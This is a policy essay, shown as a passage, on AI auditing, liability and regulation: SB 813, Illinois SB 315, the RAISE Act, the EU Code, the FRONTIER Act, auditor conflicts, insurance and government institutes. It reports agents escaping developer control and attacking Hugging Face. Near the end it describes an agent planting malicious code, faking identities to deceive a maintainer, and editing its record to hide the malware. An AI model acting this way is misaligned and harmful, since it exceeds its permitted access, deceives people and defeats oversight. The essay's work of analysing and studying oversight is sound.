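| March 2025 | Private bodies certify models | A complete defence, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Private bodies certify models | A presumption that the developer took reasonable care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
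| January 2026 | IVOs certify models | No protection among the bill's main provisions |
| July 2026 | Auditors and IVOs apply standards from a state commission | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | A state agency designates IVOs to assess risks | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The presumption in the second row might have helped developers less than it seems. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim already has to produce evidence that the defendant was careless. According to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the presumption would have applied to developers with a certificate, and under the amendment victims could have overcome it with admissible evidence that the court accepted. The score of 51 might have been enough for Larkfield's victims to overcome it.

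The signed law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives developers neither immunity nor a presumption in their favour. Under the law, an independent verification organisation (IVO) is an auditor that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks, and there is no procedure for an IVO to certify a model. If someone sues over harm from an AI model, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists this provision among amendments made in July after feedback from interested groups.

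Larkfield could therefore tell a jury that it had commissioned an audit, and the jury could still find it negligent. The sentence covers the fact that an audit took place, regardless of how well the model did or whether the auditor was an IVO. It does not specify which side the audit should help. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a commentary by lawyers on Mondaq, calls the sentence's exact meaning unclear but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

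The sentence may add little to existing law. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent people suing companies, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a defendant followed good standards. The sentence also has no practical effect until the state identifies the standards. The law gave the state until 2028 to do this, though the governor has since ordered the agency to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027.

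Supporters of SB 813 argued that independent experts could update safety standards faster than a legislature or government agency. Fathom also valued the bill's use of legal risk as a business incentive, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). But by January 2026 the legal defence had been removed from the bill, and TechNet, an industry group that had opposed it from the start, complained that it "lacks clear incentives". The complaint was reasonable, because audits under SB 813 are voluntary.

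Other critics thought any legal reward would be dangerous while developers chose their own auditors. The signed law lets IVOs accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, as long as payment does not depend on the result. The state can withdraw an IVO's designation over a conflict of interest, but the law gives victims no new right to sue the IVO and does not mention indemnities. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory insurance instead. It says SB 813 failed, but the bill became law without its liability shield. The essay also reports that Connecticut has gone further, with a pilot in which certification by one of up to five IVOs would help a company in court without shielding it completely.

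### How a defence can make safety unprofitable

A legal defence can discourage a developer from buying protection that would benefit everyone. Suppose a developer much richer than Larkfield has a model with a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion disaster. A $40 million safeguard would halve that chance. This would prevent $50 million of harm on average, so the safeguard is worth buying.

If the developer always had to pay for the whole disaster, the safeguard would save it $50 million on average, so the developer would buy it. If the developer already has a certificate that defeats the victims' claims half the time, the safeguard saves it only $25 million, which is less than the safeguard costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. The certificate therefore makes a disaster twice as likely as it would be under full liability.

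The auditor has even less reason to insist. If it is jointly liable for the disaster but has $50 million in assets, it can lose no more than that, so halving a 1% risk saves it $0.25 million on average. In the earlier example, honesty cost Larkfield's auditor an average of $2 million in lost business. An auditor facing the same choice here would need more than $400 million at stake for the expected savings from lower liability to exceed the lost business.

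Making the certificate depend on the safeguard can reverse the result. The table compares the developer's average costs, excluding the auditor's fee and assuming that any certificate works half the time.

| What the developer does | Safeguard | Average compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate, no safeguard | $0 | $100 million | $100 million |
| No certificate, buys the safeguard | $40 million | $50 million | $90 million |
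| Certificate from a strict auditor who requires the safeguard | $40 million | $25 million | $65 million |
| Certificate from a lenient auditor who does not | $0 | $50 million | $50 million |

A safe harbour is a legal protection for companies that meet a set condition, such as passing an audit. If every auditor were strict, this defence would work as its supporters intend, and a developer would save $35 million by buying the safeguard and getting a certificate. But the developer would save another $15 million by finding a lenient auditor, so a safe harbour makes opinion shopping more profitable.

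Courts could remove that advantage by examining how good the audit was. If they rejected lenient auditors' certificates more than 65% of the time and still accepted strict auditors' certificates half the time, the developer would do better with the strict auditor. Even if a certificate could support a defence with or without the safeguard, the developer would still buy the safeguard if the defence succeeded less than 20% of the time or the safeguard cost less than $25 million.

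Negligence law could also reverse the result. The example so far assumes that the developer pays for a disaster even if it was careful. Under a negligence standard, a court would probably find that the developer should have bought the safeguard, because it costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer that had bought it might owe nothing after a disaster, leaving a total cost of $40 million. Without the safeguard, the developer would pay $50 million on average, even with a certificate that worked half the time. It would therefore buy the safeguard if it trusted the court to recognise that it had been careful. That may be difficult for a judge when experts disagree about which safeguards work.

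None of these changes would be enough for Larkfield, which is worth only $2 billion. Even under full liability, halving its risk would save it $10 million, so it would not spend $40 million on the safeguard. Its customers might demand the safeguard, but Scholl points out that some buyers may welcome a lenient auditor, because they prefer new features and will not bear most of the losses from a disaster.

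### How an audit can be used against a developer

Audits can also make it easier to hold careless developers liable. Once auditors have agreed on how to test for a danger, a victim can show a jury what Larkfield should have done. SB 813 does not allow liability "solely" for failing to meet one of its standards, so a court could still consider the failure alongside other evidence.

A court can also require more precautions than an industry usually takes. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs had lost their barges and cargo in a storm. Working radios would have warned them of the weather, but most tug companies did not supply them. The court held the tugs' owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If a few developers began to give auditors twenty working days and access to internal records, Larkfield's victims could reasonably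 ask why it had chosen an audit limited to five days and a chat window.

An unfavourable finding also makes it difficult for a company to claim it did not know about a danger. Larkfield could leave the score of 51 out of its system card, but in a lawsuit the victims could demand the auditor's report and the emails in which staff explained the score away. A confidentiality clause does not normally excuse anyone from a court order to produce documents. Evidence that managers consciously ignored a serious risk could lead a California jury to award punitive damages on top of compensation. AB 1405, a companion law to SB 813, will require auditors to keep reports and supporting documents from audits of compliance with state law for at least ten years.

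A developer might try to keep an audit secret by having its lawyers commission it. Capital One, an American bank, did this with an outside firm's report on a data breach. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered Capital One to hand over the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one even without a lawsuit. A developer that always commissions a test before a launch could lose for the same reason.

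Audits can create evidence against a developer, which gives a careful developer a reason to act on the findings, but a careless one can avoid that risk by asking fewer questions or by having the auditor report the worst findings by phone. Audits are more likely to make careless developers accountable if developers cannot refuse them and auditors must put their findings in writing.

### California's suit against OpenAI

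On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and other incidents. The state accuses the company of creating a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community, and of misleading the public about how safely it tested its models. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the return of any profits from misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per defendant for each violation. No court has ruled on the allegations.

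In the opening paragraphs of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General holds OpenAI responsible for the attack and mentions no outside assessor. These paragraphs accuse the company of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, and of ignoring or missing signs that agents had escaped. The state sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. It also sued up to 100 unnamed parties, a common way to make it possible to add defendants later.

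The attorney general, Rob Bonta, takes the same general view of responsibility. According to the complaint, quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, companies developing these models "bear the responsibility of doing so safely". If the court agrees, OpenAI could not pass that responsibility to an auditor, though it might still use an auditor's work as evidence that it behaved reasonably.

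OpenAI has already used outside work to defend itself in public. Its spokesman told the Associated Press that the company had made a transparent effort to deal with the problem, which included publishing independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). In The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the spokesman's list of the company's efforts includes a separate independent report that OpenAI commissioned and published. If he meant the report by METR and Redwood, it would be weak evidence against the state's main complaint, because its agreed scope left out OpenAI's safeguards and the weeks before the attack, when the state alleges OpenAI was already missing warnings.

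The report could also help the state, because its count of about 700 agents matches the complaint's. Inviting the investigators in showed that OpenAI was willing to let outsiders examine an embarrassing failure, but it also helped establish how large that failure was.

The financial penalties could be small. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000. A court could count many more violations, for example one for each person the company misled. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could cost far more than any fine.

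## What do laws and voluntary agreements require of auditors?

California is suing OpenAI under general laws on public nuisance and misleading claims. Legislators have also begun to write rules specifically for AI developers, some of which cover outside audits. Illinois will require audits from 2028. New York passed a similar requirement but repealed it before it took effect. A bill in Congress would replace the state laws with a federal system. In Europe, developers that sign a voluntary code agree to let outsiders test their models.

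The table describes the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, as if Congress had passed it.

| Text | Must developers have an outside audit? | Who appoints the auditor? | Who pays? | What must the auditor see? | What does the public get? | What follows a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year from 2028 | Developer | Developer | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A summary and a redacted report | A fine of up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
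| California SB 53 | No | – | – | – | The extent of outside evaluators' involvement | No audit duty to break |
| California AB 1405 | No, it regulates auditors | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | Depends on the audit | A register of auditors | Complaints to the state about the auditor |
| New York RAISE Act | No | – | – | – | The extent of outside evaluators' involvement | No audit duty to break |
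| EU Code of Practice | Signatories need outside model tests, with two exemptions | Developer | Presumably the developer | Enough to carry out the tests | A summary, in some cases | Possible action under the EU's AI Act |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Yes, with a second, stricter check for the largest | Developer, from a licensed list for the stricter check | Developer | Materials, records, staff and systems | Summaries and redacted reports | Fines of up to $1 million a day, and suspension in an emergency |
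| White House Accord | No, but signatories promise to use an auditor | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | No legal penalty |

### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law resembles those of California and New York, but Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further by requiring an annual audit. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations.

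Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish and comply with a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor checks whether they have done so. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer sets its capability thresholds, but the developer chooses the thresholds, so a weak framework can still pass.

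Suppose Larkfield's revenue passes $500 million and an auditor reviews the release of its model under the Illinois rules. The auditor is allowed to see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, so it would probably find the score of 53 from January. But Larkfield's framework leaves the final interpretation of test results to the company, so the auditor might have to accept that Larkfield followed its own rules when it treated a score of 51 as below a threshold of 50. Larkfield would have more trouble defending its system card, which described outside results as broadly consistent with its own, but the Act excuses statements that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

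The right of access covers "materials" and does not mention interviews or direct use of a model. The developer may make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to take notes. The Act protects safety staff who report serious dangers to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company, but it does not include outside auditors among those recipients. An employee in the position of Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI dismissed after he worked with METR, would need protection from another law.

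Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a copy of the report. It can redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version. Another clause refers to unredacted copies they may hold, but the Act gives them no clear right to demand one.

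A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. In the earlier example, building stronger safeguards would have cost Larkfield $30 million in lost sales, so the fine alone would not persuade it to wait. Only the attorney general can seek these fines, and they do not apply to the auditor.

### Why news reports said no law required outside evaluation

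News reports in September 2026 correctly stated that no law required developers to have third-party evaluations. Pritzker had signed Illinois's SB 315 two months earlier, but it had not yet taken effect. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives the law's effective date as 1 January 2027, and the audit requirement starts a year after that. A developer that first meets the law's size threshold later has 90 days to comply.

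The audits that begin in 2028 may not involve testing any models, because an auditor could check a developer's compliance from its documents alone. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the Act does not set a minimum amount of outside testing. It also sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the public may not see the first report until well into 2028 or later.

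### California and New York

In July, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described the Illinois act as the only American AI law that requires third-party audits. New York nearly had one too. The original RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 19 December 2025, required an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Developers would have had to publish a redacted summary report and send it to the state's homeland security division.

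But Hochul had signed the act on condition that legislators amend it to bring it closer to California's SB 53, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments removed the audit requirement. They also removed a ban on releasing a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Under the original act, Larkfield might have had to defend its release in court even if its auditor had found nothing wrong.

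The final RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing a model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so.

California deliberately left audits out of SB 53, according to JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight*. The state has since regulated auditors without requiring developers to hire them. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state recognise expert auditors, and AB 1405, which CIO Dive describes as creating a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. AB 1405 became law on 9 September, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

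Under an earlier version of AB 1405, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed in July 2025, auditors would enrol with a state agency, pay a fee and describe their methods. The agency would accept reports of misconduct and share them with other agencies for enforcement. This could make careless auditors easier to discover. But that version covered only audits required by state statute, and SB 53 requires none. A register with the same limit would not cover an audit that Larkfield commissioned by choice.

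### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act sets binding duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary tool for meeting those duties, according to a statement by the chairs who led the drafting of its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. A developer that does not sign the code must still obey the Act, but can show compliance in another way.

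Signatories of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* accept a stronger commitment to outside testing than any American state has imposed. The code's safety chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) drafted, requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test their models, whereas the Illinois audit does not cover the model itself. The drafters discussed dropping the external testing requirement but kept it in the final version, according to the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge.

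Kris Yotam's wiki page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* summarises two exemptions. Under one, a developer can do without an outside evaluator if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one already found compliant. This makes sense for minor updates, since evaluators are scarce and fully testing each update would take up their time. But the comparison depends partly on how the two models perform on benchmarks. If Larkfield's own staff run those benchmarks, they could use their results to justify skipping the outside evaluation, even if an outsider would have reported a score of 51 instead of their 46.

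The other exemption applies if the developer cannot appoint a suitably qualified evaluator. This will sometimes be true, because few organisations can carry out the most difficult tests. But a developer could also bring it about by offering evaluators only five days and access through a chat window, then reporting that no qualified evaluator had accepted. The European think tank interface proposed allowing an exemption only after a four-week search had found no one. Such a search is better evidence of a real shortage if the developer must also disclose the terms it offered.

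### What would the FRONTIER Act change?

Reps. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with two other members from each party. Obernolte's office announced the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*. In September, the bill was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Dario Amodei was still calling for legislation on embedded evaluators in November.

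The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois. The requirement would apply to developers that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Auditors would gain an explicit right to access staff and systems as well as documents.

Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation (IVO). The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models that only its own staff use. It would report to the Commerce Department and the developer simultaneously, at least every six months. The developer would have two weeks to explain what it planned to do about any problems. The IVO would then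 have a week to say whether it thought the plan was adequate.

The bill defines good enough as safeguards that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard could approve a release that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would delay. Larkfield's model had a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, an expected loss of $100 million. If the model's expected benefits were $500 million, it would pass, even though Larkfield could remove the whole risk by spending $30 million on a delay. (Larkfield is too small to need an IVO, but a larger developer could face the same choice.)

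An IVO could lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, but not if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the developer failed to carry out. This would give auditors a reason to report problems. The government could also order another assessment to check an IVO's findings.

However, the bill would largely protect IVOs from lawsuits over catastrophes. Victims could sue only over death or serious physical injury, and they would need clear and convincing evidence that the IVO's wilful misconduct had caused it. In the earlier calculation, leniency would cost Larkfield's auditor $20 million if discovered, and honesty was more profitable once the chance of discovery was above 10%. If $12 million of that cost came from lawsuits that the bill would block, that threshold would rise to 25%. Immunity might still be worth having if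 no competent organisation would do the work without it.

The IVO could not block a release. If it concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An initial order could last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Ignoring an order could cost $10 million a day. A test score just over a threshold probably would not count as an imminent catastrophic risk, so developers would still decide most disputed releases. The bill would allow regulations to require corrective action in some circumstances.

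The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on AI developers' audits, risk disclosures and incident reports. According to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, the sponsors' summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. The post warns that if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, the ban on state rules could remain in force. Even if every part of the bill survived, there could be a gap in regulation, because developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and arrange their first compliance audits, while the ban has no specified delay and would presumably apply immediately.

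### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so the government could not fine a company for hiring a lenient auditor or none at all. A company that broke its promise might face a claim under other laws that it had misled the public, as California alleges OpenAI did about its testing.

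### Would an auditor with a conflict qualify?

An invented auditor, Marlow, illustrates how these texts treat independence. Larkfield provides 30% of Marlow's $10 million annual revenue, paying $1 million for an audit and $2 million for advice on safeguards. Neither company owns shares in the other, and neither payment depends on the audit's result.

| Text | Test of independence | Would Marlow qualify? |
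|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Neither company has a "financial interest" in the other, and pay does not depend on results | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | The same as in Illinois | Probably |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVO | Independence from the AI industry, with details left to regulations | Doubtful |
| California AB 1405 | Standards for independence | Depends on how the state treats consulting |
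| EU Code of Practice | The evaluator must be independent and external | Doubtful |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | None, as they require no audit | Larkfield could hire Marlow and disclose its involvement |

Whether Marlow qualifies in Illinois depends on the meaning of "financial interest", which the Act does not define. If it means ownership, Marlow qualifies. If it means any financial reason to care about the other company's success, the consulting work should disqualify Marlow, but so should the audit fee, which the Act expressly allows. A court would have to choose a meaning between these two. It might look to financial auditing, because the Act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards", a term that accountants use for standards that include independence. AI auditors have no comparable set of standards.

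The ban on paying for results would not help much, because Larkfield could end both contracts after a bad report without breaking it. If an honest report raised Marlow's chance of losing Larkfield as a client by 40 percentage points, it would cost Marlow an average of $1.2 million a year, two-thirds of it in consulting income.

The published report might not reveal the problem either. Illinois requires auditors to disclose their procedures for managing conflicts of interest and any conflicts involving people who worked on the audit. If a member of Marlow's team owned shares in Larkfield, Marlow would have to disclose that in the report. But the $2 million consulting contract belongs to the firm rather than to anyone on the team, so Marlow could argue that it need not disclose the contract.

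The FRONTIER Act would require more of IVOs, which would have to report their funding sources and demonstrate independence from the whole AI industry. The bill is designed for developers to hire IVOs, so independence cannot mean receiving no money from the industry. Officials would have 180 days to write detailed rules, and those rules would determine whether Marlow could keep its consulting contract.

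AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, describes the March 2026 version of AB 1405 as prohibiting conflicts of interest. Marlow's consulting would violate that rule if California treated consulting as a conflict, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act does for many services that accountants used to sell to companies they audited. In Europe, a developer would have to persuade regulators that an evaluator can earn 30% of its revenue from one company without depending on it.

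### Which decisions stay with the developer?

Under the Illinois law, Larkfield would still appoint the auditor. It could choose the most lenient qualified candidate and hire a different one the next year. It would not have to disclose which other auditors it had approached. The FRONTIER Act would restrict the largest developers to licensed IVOs but would let them choose among those.

Illinois decides what the audit covers, but Larkfield writes the framework that the auditor checks. If Larkfield commits to stronger safeguards at a score of 50, it risks a fine and an embarrassing report by ignoring a score of 51. Committing only to appropriate safeguards when risks are significant is much safer for the company. Compliance audits may therefore encourage vaguer frameworks unless someone also reviews the frameworks' quality. The FRONTIER Act would address this by setting minimum requirements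 for every framework and having the IVO judge those of the largest developers.

The Illinois law limits Larkfield most on access. Larkfield could no longer restrict its auditor to five days of access through a chat window if the auditor reasonably needed more. It would also lose some control over how the findings are interpreted, because the lead auditor must sign the report and state whether the company substantially complied. Larkfield could still dispute what a test score means, especially if its framework lets the company make the final decision.

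Larkfield would have to publish the report but would choose what to redact. Unlike Illinois law, the FRONTIER Act would, if enacted, let Commerce Department officials examine the unredacted version of an IVO's report and decide within 30 days whether a redaction went too far.

In Illinois, Larkfield still decides whether to release the model, and the audit may come too late to influence that decision. Larkfield could launch on 1 March and hire that year's auditor in the autumn. The auditor might then report that the company had broken its framework, but only after customers had been using the model for eight months or more.

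## Could someone other than the developer appoint the auditor?

Illinois, the FRONTIER Act and the EU's code all leave the developer to hire its own auditor. Researchers have proposed giving a common fund, an insurer or a government more say over who audits Larkfield.

### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that developers pay into an AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. For leading companies that spend between $19 billion and $100 billion, that would be roughly $10 million to $50 million, similar to what large listed companies pay for a financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, set minimum qualifications for assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

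If someone other than Larkfield appointed its auditor, most of the pressure on the auditor would disappear. A harsh report could still annoy Larkfield, but Larkfield would no longer decide whether to rehire the auditor.

The fund might come under the same pressure instead. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the developers, to bring together the founding contributors and provide the initial money. If five developers spent $100 billion, $80 billion, $60 billion, $40 billion and $20 billion, the fund would collect $150 million, a third of it from the largest company. If that company threatened to leave after a harsh report, the fund would have to choose between keeping that money and keeping its auditor. A mandatory government levy would remove the threat.

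A fund also doesn't give an auditor access to Larkfield's records. Koivula and Tlaie write that assessors must have sufficient access, but they leave the rules on transparency to future standards. A developer that disliked its assigned auditor could pay the levy and still show the auditor very little.

Their model is the German TÜV system. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed someone in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. TÜV Rheinland, which failed to notice PIP's fraudulent breast implants, belongs to the same tradition. By then the manufacturer was choosing and paying its own certifier, so an inspection body's history does little to protect it from the conflict of interest this arrangement creates.

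### Drawing lots among three auditors

Suppose only three organisations can audit an advanced developer, and each can do two audits a year. The fund then has six places for five developers. If it draws lots every year, Larkfield has a one in three chance of getting the same auditor again. This does little harm, because the chance is the same whether the auditor's last report was favourable or critical.

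Ties between auditors and developers cause more trouble. If one of the three auditors promotes Larkfield's products and another designed its tests, only one is left to audit it, so a draw would make no difference. The fund would also struggle to suspend a careless auditor, because the other two could carry out only four of the five audits.

Annual draws would waste time as well. If an auditor needs three months to learn how a developer trains its models, it spends a quarter of a one-year assignment learning, but only a twelfth of a three-year one. Koivula and Tlaie favour replacing assessors after a set period. With three-year terms in a fixed order, Larkfield's first auditor would return after six years away. But Larkfield would know which auditor was coming next, and could offer that auditor's staff jobs in the meantime. Drawing the successor by lot shortly before the handover would make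 this harder.

The fund could partly address Scholl's complaint that random assignment removes the reward for better tests by weighting the draw. It could give the best auditor a 40% chance of each assignment and the others 35% and 25%. With five audits a year and a limit of two per auditor, 40% is the most it could offer. Auditors would then compete to impress the fund, which would need staff who could tell good work from bad.

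More money would not quickly produce more auditors. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* At first, a fund might do more good by paying to train auditors than by paying for more audits.

### Licensed private regulators

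In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Hadfield and Clark propose letting developers choose a private regulator, but only from a list that the government controls. (Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University. Jack Clark works for Anthropic, which the scheme would regulate.) The government would set a target, such as a low accident rate for self-driving cars, and license private regulators that could show their methods achieved it. Every developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could switch to another.

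These private regulators would have more power than an ordinary auditor. They could write detailed rules, demand data and collect fines. Their authority would come partly from the government and partly from their contract with the developer.

Hadfield and Clark use biological weapons as their example for advanced AI models. The government would set a date by which developers had to hire a licensed testing company. An expert group would license only companies whose work justified high confidence that a model did not make it easier for terrorists to produce dangerous toxins. The group would define "high confidence" and revise the definition as the tests improved.

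Fathom's version, the IVO, is milder. In Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, developers opt in to gain a "trusted signal" and legal clarity. Scholl points out that Fathom left out the power to impose penalties short of withdrawing a certificate. An IVO could therefore punish Larkfield only by withdrawing its certificate, and would probably lose Larkfield's fees by doing so.

Scholl expects developers to choose whichever IVO is cheapest and fastest. Hadfield and Clark expect something similar, and want it. In their scheme, private regulators compete on cost and efficiency, and the threat of losing their licence keeps them from lowering standards to do so. The dispute is therefore about whether officials would notice that a regulator's standards had slipped, and whether they would then act.

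Officials can't learn much by counting AI catastrophes the way they count car accidents. Suppose a model has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster under a strict regulator and a 3% chance under a lenient one. If each regulator oversees five models for two years, the chance of no disaster is 90% under the strict one and 74% under the lenient one. Both would probably have clean records when their licences came up for renewal.

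Officials would have to test the regulators directly. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government could check a private regulator of drones by trying to break into the drones' software. For AI, officials could train hidden faults into 20 models and ask each regulator to examine them. If one regulator found the faults in six models and a competitor found them in 15, luck would be unlikely to explain the difference. But officials would need considerable expertise to build such a test, and Hadfield and Clark accept that governments would still have to recruit technical staff.

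Acting on the result may be harder than getting it. The threat to withdraw a regulator's licence is credible only if other regulators can take over its clients, and Hadfield and Clark admit that a competitive market is unlikely where only two or three companies develop a particular kind of AI. They also propose suspensions and conditions, which would be less disruptive than closing a regulator down.

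Scholl replies that government certification did not make the rating agencies careful before 2008, because any penalty was about a decade away. Hadfield and Clark blame the same failure on a lack of oversight, since the agencies were shielded from liability and no government body formally supervised them. They also cite the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which followed repeated warnings from inspectors that the aviation regulator's oversight was inadequate. These cases are good evidence that a licence achieves little when nobody checks the licence holder, but weaker evidence about a well-funded supervisor, because neither industry had one.

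Hadfield and Clark see another advantage in having officials supervise five or ten private regulators instead of perhaps 1,000 companies. This would help with the many businesses that build AI into their products, but much less with the most advanced models, since supervising three regulators is hardly easier than supervising five developers.

### Insurers

An essay from the Institute for Law & AI, first published by AI Frontiers, proposes making developers buy liability insurance, so that whoever judges the risk has money at stake. Before setting a premium, an insurer would examine Larkfield or hire someone to do it. If the insurer was too lenient, it would pay part of the victims' claims without anyone having to prove it had been careless, as they might have to with an auditor.

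Larkfield would still choose the insurer and could look for one that asked few questions. The insurer would also have its own interests. It would gain by disputing claims after a disaster and have little reason to publish an assessment that competing insurers could use.

Very large losses are a more serious problem. In the earlier example, removing a 1% risk of a $10 billion disaster was worth only $20 million to Larkfield, less than the $30 million that a delay would have cost. Suppose the law requires $500 million of cover, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out. The risk then adds $5 million to the premium, so the delay is worth $25 million to Larkfield. That is still less than the delay costs, so Larkfield releases on time. Larkfield would delay only if the law required more than $1 billion of cover.

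Insurers might not sell that much coverage. They usually set prices by looking at past claims, and a company that insures thousands of factories sees enough fires to correct its pricing mistakes. If five developers each had a 1% annual risk of causing a disaster, there would be one every 20 years on average. An insurer that charged too little could look profitable for most of that time. Koivula and Tlaie also warn that AI risks may be systemic and global, unlike car accidents. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault could lead to claims from all of them at once.

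An insurer that can't judge a developer may refuse to cover it rather than pay for a thorough audit. Some insurers are already withdrawing from AI coverage. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safety controls exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and that insurers never developed the checks they needed to reduce the risk as well as price it.

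If insurance were compulsory and nobody would sell it, the government might have to cover the largest losses. Insurers would then have no reason to worry about losses above their own limit. Insurance seems better suited to smaller, more frequent harms, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's systems, because insurers would soon have claims to learn from.

Insurers could also encourage audits without a new law. Miles Brundage of AVERI expects large customers to press for audits, and insurers or investors could make them a condition of doing business, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). AVERI's funders include Fathom and the AI Underwriting Company, an insurer, and both have an interest in how the audit market develops.

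### Government institutes

A government can also employ the examiners itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test advanced models. Taxpayers fund them and officials appoint their staff, so a developer cannot threaten to take its fees elsewhere.

The developer can still refuse to give the institutes access. Hadfield and Clark note that neither country requires developers to use the tests its institute has built. An institute that needs a developer's permission has the same reason as METR to stay on good terms with it, although ministers can put pressure on a company in ways that a nonprofit can't.

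AISI has been willing to publish embarrassing results. In the summer of 2026 it reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken potentially harmful action against real people during its tests. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* describes an agent that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented several identities to persuade a maintainer to approve it. When someone noticed the malware, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

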